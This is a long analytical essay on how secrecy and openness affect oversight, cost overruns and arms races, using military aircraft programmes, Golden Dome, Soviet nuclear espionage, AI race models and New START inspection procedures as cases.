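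The F-117 had more trouble. It first flew in June 1981, about a year late, and the first production aircraft crashed before the Air Force had accepted it. But a squadron was ready for combat by late 1983, and the aircraft did well in the 1991 Gulf War. Its cost is harder to judge because the Air Force planned to buy about 20 and ended up with 59, so there is no clear starting estimate to compare with the final total.

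These aircraft show that a programme without public scrutiny can still deliver roughly what its managers promised. Admirers of Lockheed, including the Moynihan commission on government secrecy, have sometimes given secrecy part of the credit. If few people know about a project, few can add requirements, demand briefings or insist on a share of the work for their district.

The usual reply is that the U-2 and F-117 succeeded because they had small teams, clear goals and short production runs. Comparing the F-117 with the A-12 supports this. Both were secret stealth aircraft of the 1980s, so secrecy cannot explain why one worked and the other did not. Lockheed flew two small demonstrators before the Air Force committed to the F-117, and built the F-117 with engines and flight controls from existing aircraft. Two rival companies split the work on the A-12 about equally, built no demonstrator,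 and agreed prices for three batches of production aircraft before the first test flight.

The U-2's designers had an even simpler task. They had to get a camera very high over the Soviet Union, and they could sacrifice almost everything else. Lockheed based the design on a fighter it was already building.

Secrecy may have helped to keep these teams small, but it was not the only way. In the early 1970s the Air Force openly paid two companies to build prototypes of a light, simple fighter, and the winner became the F-16. Secrecy also did not keep the A-12 simple, because the Pentagon wanted one design to serve the Navy and, in a modified version, the Air Force.

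These successes are also less reassuring about larger programmes because the production runs were so short. The managers of a project for 20 aircraft have little opportunity to overbuild because they soon finish, and the people who ordered the aircraft soon find out whether it works. The American nuclear build-up lasted for decades, and its managers never had to test their war plans in use. If secrecy is most dangerous in long programmes with a vague end point, the U-2 is weak evidence about how dangerous it can be.

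Both aircraft also had overseers who cared more about results than about expanding the programme. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 himself and kept control of its flights. Richard Bissell, a CIA official, ran the project with a small staff and dealt directly with Lockheed's chief designer. These overseers were few, but they had access to the figures and the power to stop the work.

### What openness changed in Switzerland and for Sentinel

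Switzerland's parliament voted for 100 Mirages in June 1961. In May 1964 the government asked for another 576 million francs, which would bring the total to two-thirds more than parliament had approved. Cost increases made up 220 million of the request. The military had decided to build the aircraft in Switzerland under licence, add better electronics and adapt them for several kinds of mission. Parliament had not known all the costs of these choices.

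Members felt deceived and refused to consider the request. They set up the first parliamentary inquiry in Swiss history, which reported within three months and accused the Military Department of deceiving the government, parliament and the public. Parliament cut the order to 57 aircraft. The chiefs of aviation and of the general staff left their posts, and the minister responsible resigned in 1966.

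The Mirage affair shows that officials can hide costs from a legislature without classifying them, simply by leaving them out of what they tell it. But once members of the Swiss parliament learned the new price, they could investigate, publish what they found and buy fewer aircraft. Britain's parliament could not respond in these ways while Chevaline was secret.

Sentinel's costs were public from the beginning, and an American law, Nunn-McCurdy, made the Pentagon announce the overrun. The law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a programme's cost per unit rises 15 per cent above its current baseline. If the rise reaches 25 per cent, the programme ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do the job. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a rise of at least 37 per cent. By July the Pentagon had increased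 that estimate to 81 per cent, mostly because of silos, launch centres and communications rather than the missile itself.

The Pentagon certified Sentinel and continued the programme, and Congress kept funding it. The figures were public, so critics could read them and propose extending the life of the Minuteman III instead, but they did not have the votes to change the decision.

The overruns did not come to light any faster in the open programmes, either. The contractors admitted the A-12 overrun about 29 months after signing the development contract. The Swiss government revealed its overrun 35 months after parliament's vote, and the Air Force reported Sentinel's 40 months after the Pentagon approved full development. The starting points are not exactly equivalent, and three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they give no support to the idea that overruns emerge much sooner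 in open programmes. Managers usually learn of problems first, and in all three programmes the full cost became clear only after the work was well under way.

### The Navy's next aircraft

The Super Hornet is an unusually close comparison for the A-12 because the Navy turned to it after the A-12 collapsed, and its main contractor, McDonnell Douglas, was one of the two companies that had failed on the A-12. Congress limited development spending to $4.88 billion in 1990 prices, and development stayed within that limit. The aircraft first flew in November 1995, slightly ahead of schedule.

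Outsiders argued about the Super Hornet in public throughout the programme. In 1996 GAO said that it would be only marginally better than the existing Hornet and that the Navy should consider buying more of the older model. The following year a Pentagon review cut the planned purchase from 1,000 to 548. When test pilots found that one wing could suddenly drop during manoeuvres, newspapers reported it, and the Navy had to explain how it would fix the problem.

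The two aircraft differed in more than openness. The Super Hornet enlarged an existing design, while the A-12 needed new materials and a shape unlike anything the Navy had flown. The Super Hornet also came just after Congress and the Navy had seen the A-12 fail. According to Abba, the A-12 affair made senior officials take contractors' cost data more seriously. By April 2000 the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts were together only 5.5 per cent over budget, although the work was on average just 60 per cent complete. Part of the Super Hornet's success may therefore have come from lessons the Pentagon learned from the A-12.

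### Golden Dome: two estimates for two different systems

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, does not fit neatly into any row of the table because the government announces how much money it wants but has published little about what it will build. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, says it will cost $185 billion, up from the $175 billion that President Donald Trump announced in May 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of such a shield at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

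The two estimates, which differ by a factor of more than six, are for different systems. The Pentagon had not told the budget office which weapons it would deploy or how many, so the office designed its own system that could do what Trump's executive order had asked for. It called this "one illustrative approach", not an estimate of the administration's plan, according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). It said the missing details made the long-term cost of the actual plan "impossible to estimate", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported.

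The 20 years of operation explain only a little of the gap. Buying the budget office's system would cost just over $1 trillion (DefenseScoop, 2026), still more than five times Guetlein's figure. Space-based interceptors, weapons in orbit that would destroy missiles soon after launch, account for more than half of the $1.2 trillion.

The number of interceptors a shield needs depends on the size of the attack it must stop. Interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. Suppose that one in 50 is within reach and that each can destroy one missile. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take 500 interceptors, and stopping 100 would take 5,000. An honest cost estimate for a shield against a small attack can therefore be a fraction of the estimate for a shield against a larger one.

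The administration's aims may be narrower than the executive order suggested. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (October 2026) described the purpose as defence against rogue attacks and attempts to destroy the national leadership. At a hearing on 29 September, Senator Angus King said that, judging by the cost estimates, nationwide coverage was "not in the cards", and asked whom the system would protect (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

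The $185 billion figure might be realistic if the Pentagon is planning a smaller shield, but it is probably far too low if the Pentagon still intends to do everything in the order. Outsiders could settle much of this if they had a list of the planned weapons and their numbers. But Golden Dome's office first briefed the budget office only five days before the September hearing, more than four months after the $1.2 trillion estimate came out. Guetlein had criticised the estimate during those months.

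It is not clear how much of this is due to secrecy. The Pentagon forbade officials to talk about Golden Dome in 2025, according to *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026). But in May 2026 the project was still at an early stage, and its managers may not have had a settled design to share. By November the Pentagon could no longer say it had nothing to show. It had a "defined architecture" and aimed for a first working version in the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (Minadeo, 2026).

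Golden Dome has also avoided the usual yearly appropriation. Congress gave it nearly $25 billion through reconciliation in 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion more by the same route and only $398 million in ordinary funds. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriators called this "overreliance" a threat to the project's success. Their bill adds $9.4 billion to the ordinary funds, a little over half of the total the Pentagon wanted. It also abolishes the project's separate funding lines, moves the money into two existing ones, and requires an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment.

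The Senate Appropriations Committee supports the Golden Dome shield. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that one-time money makes long programmes harder to plan, and complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after getting them. Golden Dome's deputy director says her programme has committed all of its share.

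Avoiding the yearly process has now become a problem for the project. Guetlein warned in August that the project was at risk unless Congress agreed on how to fund it, and acknowledged that the Pentagon's choice of funding method was a main cause of that risk. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has said a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

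### How much six cases can establish

Secrecy does not always ruin a programme, since the U-2 and F-117 were secret and worked. It is also not the only cause of large overruns, which occurred in the open Mirage and Sentinel programmes. But the A-12 provides unusually good evidence that restricting access can keep a competent reviewer from seeing figures that would quickly have alarmed him.

These six programmes cannot show how often secrecy does such harm, or how much it adds to costs on average. There are too few of them, and they are well known partly because they turned out very well or very badly. They also differed greatly in technical difficulty. Governments tend to classify their most ambitious weapons, which also tend to go over budget, so secret programmes could cost more than planned even if secrecy itself added nothing to the cost.

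A systematic study would need to separate these causes, and nobody appears to have published one that compares cost growth in classified and open programmes. Researchers have studied open programmes in detail. RAND found in 2006 that completed American weapons programmes had cost about 46 per cent more, on average, than estimated at the start of full development. Studies of this kind rely on the Pentagon's regular cost reports to Congress, which generally leave out the most secret programmes. Still, because large overruns are normal in open programmes, a single overrun in a secret one is weak evidence that secrecy was the cause.

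Another approach is to follow one programme, such as the B-2 stealth bomber, from secrecy into the open, which keeps the technology the same. While the aircraft was secret, the Air Force planned to buy 132. It released a cost estimate in December 1988. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cut the number to 75 in 1990, and the Air Force eventually got 21. Public anger over the price contributed to the cuts, but the Soviet Union was collapsing in the same years, so the bomber was also losing its main purpose.

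GAO or another auditor with clearance could make a better comparison. The Pentagon has had to give the defence committees cost figures for its special access programmes, and an auditor could use them to calculate how much each programme's cost had grown. The auditor could then match secret programmes with open ones of similar size and novelty and publish only the averages, which would reveal nothing about any particular weapon.

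Even such a study would measure overruns rather than overbuilding, and the six cases are weak evidence about overbuilding too. The A-12 programme produced no aircraft, the U-2 programme delivered exactly what the CIA had ordered, and the Swiss ended up with fewer Mirages than they had planned. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990), published a week before the Navy cancelled the aircraft, came closer to the question. It recommended that the Pentagon reconsider how many A-12s it needed, since the Navy might soon have 12 carriers or fewer instead of 14.

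## The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy argue that it slows the spread of dangerous knowledge, protects forces from attack, hides weaknesses that might invite one, and avoids alarming a rival into an arms race. Secrecy may be worth a missed cost overrun if it stops a rival from copying or destroying a weapon.

### Hiding forces, weaknesses and progress

Critics have little reason to object to secrecy about where weapons are, because it can reduce the number a country needs. Suppose a country wants 20 missiles to survive a surprise attack. If they sit in silos that a rival has mapped, and the rival aims two warheads at each silo, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying it, only about 9 per cent of the missiles will survive. The country therefore needs about 220. If it hides them on submarines at sea, it may need little more than 20. It can still publish how many submarines it has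 and what they cost.

The early Soviet atomic project had a weakness worth hiding. In August 1945 its managers did not know where they would get their uranium, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). General Groves, who ran the American project, was trying to keep the world's supply in Western hands. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. Admitting the shortage would have undermined this show of confidence and shown Groves that his policy was working. The admission is less likely to have invited an attack. Holloway says that Stalin did not expect a war soon, and the United States was sending its soldiers home.

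Secrecy can also avoid provoking rivals into a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without openly testing one, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that this secrecy helped it avoid a race. By contrast, Sputnik was public knowledge, and President Eisenhower quickly made the American satellite programme urgent after having given it low priority.

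But a rival may notice the secrecy itself. According to a review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway's history of the Soviet project, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from American journals and took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb. A rival who can see nothing may also assume the worst, as American forecasters did during the missile gap.

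### What Soviet spies took

The Manhattan Project is a good test of whether secrecy slows the spread of dangerous knowledge. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but those who did passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction begins. Moscow received it from two spies, which helped convince Soviet officials that it was not an American trick. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test in August 1949. The simpler Hiroshima design would have been less useful to them, because it needed highly enriched uranium and the Soviet Union produced none until 1951.

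Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, also gave the Soviet Union the theory behind the best American method of enriching uranium. The United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant because it did not know which would work best. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pointed out that Fuchs's information could have spared Soviet planners such false starts. Holloway says the Soviets pursued every route anyway because Stalin was in a hurry.

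According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs told his courier in September 1945 how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Soviet analysts could use the stolen figures to estimate how many bombs the United States could make. When Senator McMahon became chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy more than three years later, he did not know how many bombs the country had.

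Groves kept the Manhattan Project secret from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. He had worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off. His security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Historians identified a fourth spy inside the project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project*, 2019). Groves later told Congress that his system had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty.

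### How much time the spies saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee's staff estimated that Fuchs and three others had sped it up by at least 18 months. Neither Dean nor the staff had access to Soviet records. Holloway, who later interviewed Soviet scientists, wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies that it saved two to three years.

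Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to laboriously check everything the spies gave them. He accepts that the spying removed a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, though it also treats Holloway's figure as an informed guess.

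These estimates give a rough idea of what better secrecy could have achieved. If spying saved two years, stopping every spy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about two years but could not have prevented it. In 1941 two Soviet physicists had already calculated that ten kilograms of the right material would be enough for a bomb. Problems with materials and machinery also caused long delays. A fault shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany had saved a year on an earlier experimental reactor.

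Soviet secrecy wasted part of the spies' work. In October 1941 Moscow obtained a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Kurchatov later had to hide the source of his information from his own scientists. He suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them do the research themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

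Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). Groves wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss. The report omitted the most sensitive technical details, but the Soviet project used it as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for thousands of engineers. Gordin thinks the officials who opposed publication were "more right than wrong". The example is awkward for advocates of openness, because a legislator would also ask for an outline of a programme's scale and methods.

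A two-year delay to the Soviet bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, after refusing in 1948, partly because he thought his new bomb would keep the United States out. But he had other reasons to change his mind, including the Communist victory in China in 1949.

Over a longer period, secrecy about bomb design did less. The knowledge soon spread, and even fairly poor countries such as North Korea eventually built weapons. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because other governments decided against them. Alliances, controls on nuclear exports and the threat of sanctions helped persuade those governments. Secrecy may still have helped by giving governments time to put these measures in place.

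### A race in which knowledge adds danger

Information can be dangerous even if it contains no designs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. They say it also applies to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

In the two-team version, each team has a capability, *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

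A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When enmity is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given the other's choice. The examples below use an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, but one in ten of its wins would end in disaster. Its chance of winning without disaster would fall to about 49 per cent, so the cut is not worth making.

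Now suppose each team learns only its own capability. Its best choice of safety level is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), which here is half its capability. A weak team takes more risk because it will probably lose anyway. Stronger teams also cut safety, but by less. The more capable team always wins. The winner's capability averages two-thirds of µ, or 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

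Finally, suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader's is 1.5 and the laggard's 1.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the laggard could beat it with any safety below 0.3. To stop the laggard from gaining by undercutting it, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80 per cent. If each team had known only its own capability, the leader would have chosen 0.75 and the risk would have been 25 per cent.

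Public information makes an uneven race safer. A team with a capability of 1.6 can choose full safety if it knows that its rival's capability is 0.2, but it runs a 20 per cent risk if it doesn't know. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Across all possible pairs of teams, public information adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones, and the average risk with it is 42 per cent.

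The paper's abstract presents this as a general rule, in which danger increases as teams know more about each other. Its formulas are less sweeping, as the second row shows:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, private information is more dangerous than public information. When capabilities are public, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety for a given gap, because a laggard that minds losing less is easier to deter. When capabilities are private, the same change raises it by only a third.

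### Adding luck

Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the team with the lower score a chance as well. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

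Luck can reverse this result. In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. At lower values, a small lead guarantees little, so two evenly matched states gain less by cutting safety and become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and weak ones keep taking risks. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

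Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a project or in a new field. They conclude that openness about capabilities is safer then, and that secrecy is safer near the finish. Their historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. They treat South Africa's programme as a close race with a capable leader, although both superpowers were decades ahead of it. They also use the American missile build-up to show that private information can be dangerous, but much of the build-up was a race to produce more of an existing weapon, which is not the kind of race they set out to model.

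The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if hostility is moderate, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of that paper, report that under high hostility a wider gap increases the risk. A very hostile rival may therefore become more reckless if it learns how far behind it is.

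### What the models leave out

In these models, a team that cannot see its rival still knows the true range of possible capabilities and how likely each one is, so its estimates are not systematically wrong. American forecasters lacked that knowledge during the missile gap. The Manhattan Project also began partly out of fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Better information might have slowed that race.

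The safest condition in the models, complete ignorance, is also hard to create on purpose, because a government cannot easily avoid knowing how good its own scientists are. A project that knows nothing about its rivals cannot be sure that it is ahead. As a commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* noted, a cautious project would therefore assume that its rivals are at least as far along as it is. It may then do as little safety work as it can, even if it is ahead.

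The models contain no overseers, which is their most important omission for judging oversight. "Public information" means that each team knows the other's capability, not that a legislature, an auditor or a regulator knows what a project costs, what it is for or how safe it is. In the example with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, suppose an inspector could see both teams' safety levels and enforce a minimum of 0.8. The risk of disaster could then never exceed 20 per cent, however close the race was. The models show that publishing who is ahead can be dangerous, but that is not a reason to keep safety levels from an inspector.

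Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree to take fewer risks than each would take alone, but they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs.

### Which information helps a rival, and which helps an overseer

Nick Bostrom, one of the original model's three authors, later wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which treats openness as several separate choices with different effects. The table summarises his view of each.

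| What a project discloses | How it affects rivals | How it helps outsiders check the project |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results and source code | Helps them catch up, so the race becomes closer | Lets outside experts study the system directly |
| Safety methods and known risks | Gives them little advantage if it reveals nothing else | Lets outsiders find mistakes and improve the methods |
| Capabilities and expected progress | May intensify the race | Helps governments prepare or intervene |
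| Goals, plans and who is in charge | May reassure them | Lets outsiders judge and supervise the purpose |

His main worry about publishing science and code is that a leader with close competitors cannot pause without risking its lead. If making a system safe takes six months after everything else works, a project that is two months ahead must either skip that work or risk being overtaken, while a project that is a year ahead can do the work and still finish first.

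Bostrom also gives a reason to think outsiders help more with safety than with performance. Developers find out fairly quickly if a system performs badly, but they can believe for a long time that an unsafe system is safe, so they need an outsider's opinion more on safety.

Weapons programmes fit these distinctions quite well. The analyst who found the A-12's overrun needed the contractors' cost reports, not the details that made the aircraft hard to detect. A rival would have gained far more from those details than from the cost reports.

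The categories overlap, however. The Smyth Report was meant to explain the bomb to citizens, but it also helped Soviet engineers. British ministers refused to publish Chevaline's yearly spending because it would have revealed the project's timetable. Bostrom therefore wants outsiders to work on safety only where this does not disclose too much sensitive information.

Governments can reduce the conflict by choosing who receives the information. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* argues that they should keep hazardous knowledge from outsiders but let it circulate among decision-makers. American officials often divided nuclear information between services and agencies instead, so war planners escaped criticism from colleagues who also had clearances. The essay argues that a government should not let people work on a plan if it does not trust them with the facts they need. This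 rule would have helped the Navy challenge the Strategic Air Command, but it would not have given Congress or the public a say.

Bostrom also thinks that openness about science does less harm when the dangerous stage is far off, because the information would probably have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore publish early and stop later. But if rivals know that it can stop, its early openness gives them little assurance that it will eventually share the benefits.

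Information about capability is the hardest to handle, because rivals and overseers both want it, as McMahon recognised when he hesitated over publishing the size of the stockpile. Keeping the number secret protects a country only while its rival cannot find it out. In the 1940s Soviet intelligence was learning American production rates that most of Congress did not know.

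## Transparency and verification in nuclear arms control

If a government publishes the size of its stockpile, its rival still has to decide whether to believe the figure. Transparency and verification are separate measures, although critics of secret weapons programmes tend to recommend them together. A government can have either without the other, and neither replaces a domestic audit.

Transparency relies on what a programme's managers disclose, while verification lets another party check their statements and promises. Verification requires someone to collect evidence through satellites, inspectors or spies, which is called monitoring, and someone to judge what the evidence shows. In a domestic audit, officials examine a programme for their own government or legislature.

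| | Who does it | What it can establish | Failure it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The programme's managers | What they say they have | Guesswork by rivals and voters |
| Monitoring | Usually a rival state | What outsiders can see | Inflated estimates of a rival's force |
| Verification | Other parties to an agreement | Whether a state is keeping its promise | Secret cheating, and the fear of it |
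| Domestic audit | Auditors or legislators with access | Whether the weapons are necessary and worth the price | Inflated requirements and hidden overruns |

Satellites largely ended the mistaken belief in a missile gap, which had resulted from poor monitoring. They could not have shown that American planners had misread James Schlesinger's instruction, an error that called for a domestic audit. Soviet inspectors would have counted American warheads without examining the planners' reasons for wanting them. An agreed limit can still restrain overbuilding, because it caps the number of weapons however many targets planners find.

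### The plans of 1946

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from building bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have made any enrichment plant under national control a violation, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out its purpose.

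Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it was the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would share its knowledge and give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, then work out the controls.

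Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet uranium and industry while the United States still had the only bombs. The survey would have shown how little uranium the Soviet project had, and could have helped American planners choose targets. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong essay, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to tell that the Soviet Union was building its own.

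American secrecy became stricter during the talks. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped officials from sharing weapons information even with Britain. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines these years for lessons about other technologies and concludes that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part. Secrecy probably did not decide the outcome in 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine terms on which he would have stopped it. The talks continued until the first Soviet test in 1949.

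### Counting silos from space

Satellites eventually made agreements possible without inspectors. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year limit on offensive missiles. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

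This way of monitoring restricted what the two sides could limit. A satellite could photograph a missile silo, which took months to dig, but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried or how many spare missiles were in a warehouse. The negotiators therefore froze the number of launchers, at 1,054 land-based ones for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each country could verify that the other was complying, but the agreement did not limit warheads. Both kept replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several, and their strategic warheads multiplied.

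Satellites could also reveal a violation without ending it. In 1983 they showed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989.

### Data, notifications and inspectors

By the 1980s both sides had missiles on mobile launchers, which could leave a site soon after a satellite had photographed it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk, in Russia.

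Since then, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report by congressional researchers, treaties have required the two sides to exchange data, notify each other of changes and accept inspections to confirm the data. These measures reinforce one another. Suppose Russia declares a missile's serial number and base, then notifies the United States that it has moved the missile to a repair plant. American satellites can look for the transporter, and inspectors who visit either place can check the number. To hide the missile, Russia would need a false account consistent with all this evidence.

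The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied these methods to long-range weapons, and New START replaced it in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) lists each side's limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads.

START assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors confirmed only that a missile carried no more than that number. Under New START, they checked how many warheads a missile actually carried, and every missile and bomber had its own identification tag. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes these changes as a significant improvement.

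New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that these were equivalent to 28 under START, because each of those ten visits could do the work of two earlier ones. Inspections also had to cover only 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 in four countries under START. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* disagrees, arguing that checks should become stricter as arsenals shrink because each hidden weapon then matters more. New START ended permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, so American inspectors could no longer count missiles as they left.

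### One inspection, step by step

An American inspection of a Russian base with missiles in silos went roughly as follows under New START:

1. The US government gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice before a team landed at an agreed airport, but did not say which base the team would visit.
2. Russian escorts examined the inspectors' equipment. The team leader then named the base, and the crews there had to stop moving missiles in or out.
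3. At the base, Russian officers told the team how many deployed missiles it had and how many warheads each one carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile.
5. A Russian crew opened the silo, put covers over the warheads to hide their shape, and let the inspectors see the front of the missile.
6. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declared number. If the Russians said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector.
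7. The leaders of both teams signed a report.

Slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee describe such reports as factual accounts of what happened on site. The governments decided later whether the facts amounted to a violation.

Much of the procedure was meant to prevent cheating. Under START, the US State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to watch the edge of the silo continuously, so that nobody could remove a warhead before the count. The covers were also a concern because a large one might hide an extra warhead. For one Russian missile, the SS-25, the two countries agreed on additional measurements and seals, which the US Department of Defense describes. Inspectors could use these to confirm that the crew had fitted the cover in the same way as at an earlier demonstration.

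Because the inspectors chose the missile after hearing the figures, Russia had to make all the figures accurate. Such inspections are much better at catching large-scale cheating than a few extra warheads. If a country has secretly put extra warheads on 30 of its 300 missiles, one inspection of a randomly chosen missile has a 10 per cent chance of finding the cheating, and ten inspections have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it has cheated on only three missiles, ten inspections have about a 10 per cent chance.

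The count never included most warheads. It covered those on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber, however many the bomber could carry. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 1,670 were on long-range missiles or at bomber bases, and most of the rest were in storage. Russia had about 4,400, of which 1,796 were deployed. The rest, 810 long-range warheads and all 1,794 of its shorter-range ones, were in storage. More than half of each country's usable warheads were therefore outside the limits, as were the thousands of retired warheads not yet dismantled.

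### Proving that a warhead is real

To verify a limit on stored warheads, inspectors would need to recognise one. Otherwise a country could dismantle dummies in front of them and keep the real weapons. The US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment used by START inspectors, which included a detector that counted neutrons for 150 or 1,000 seconds. The detector could help confirm that an object was not nuclear, but a high reading would not prove that it was a warhead, because other radioactive materials emit neutrons too. More detailed measurements could prove it but would reveal design secrets.

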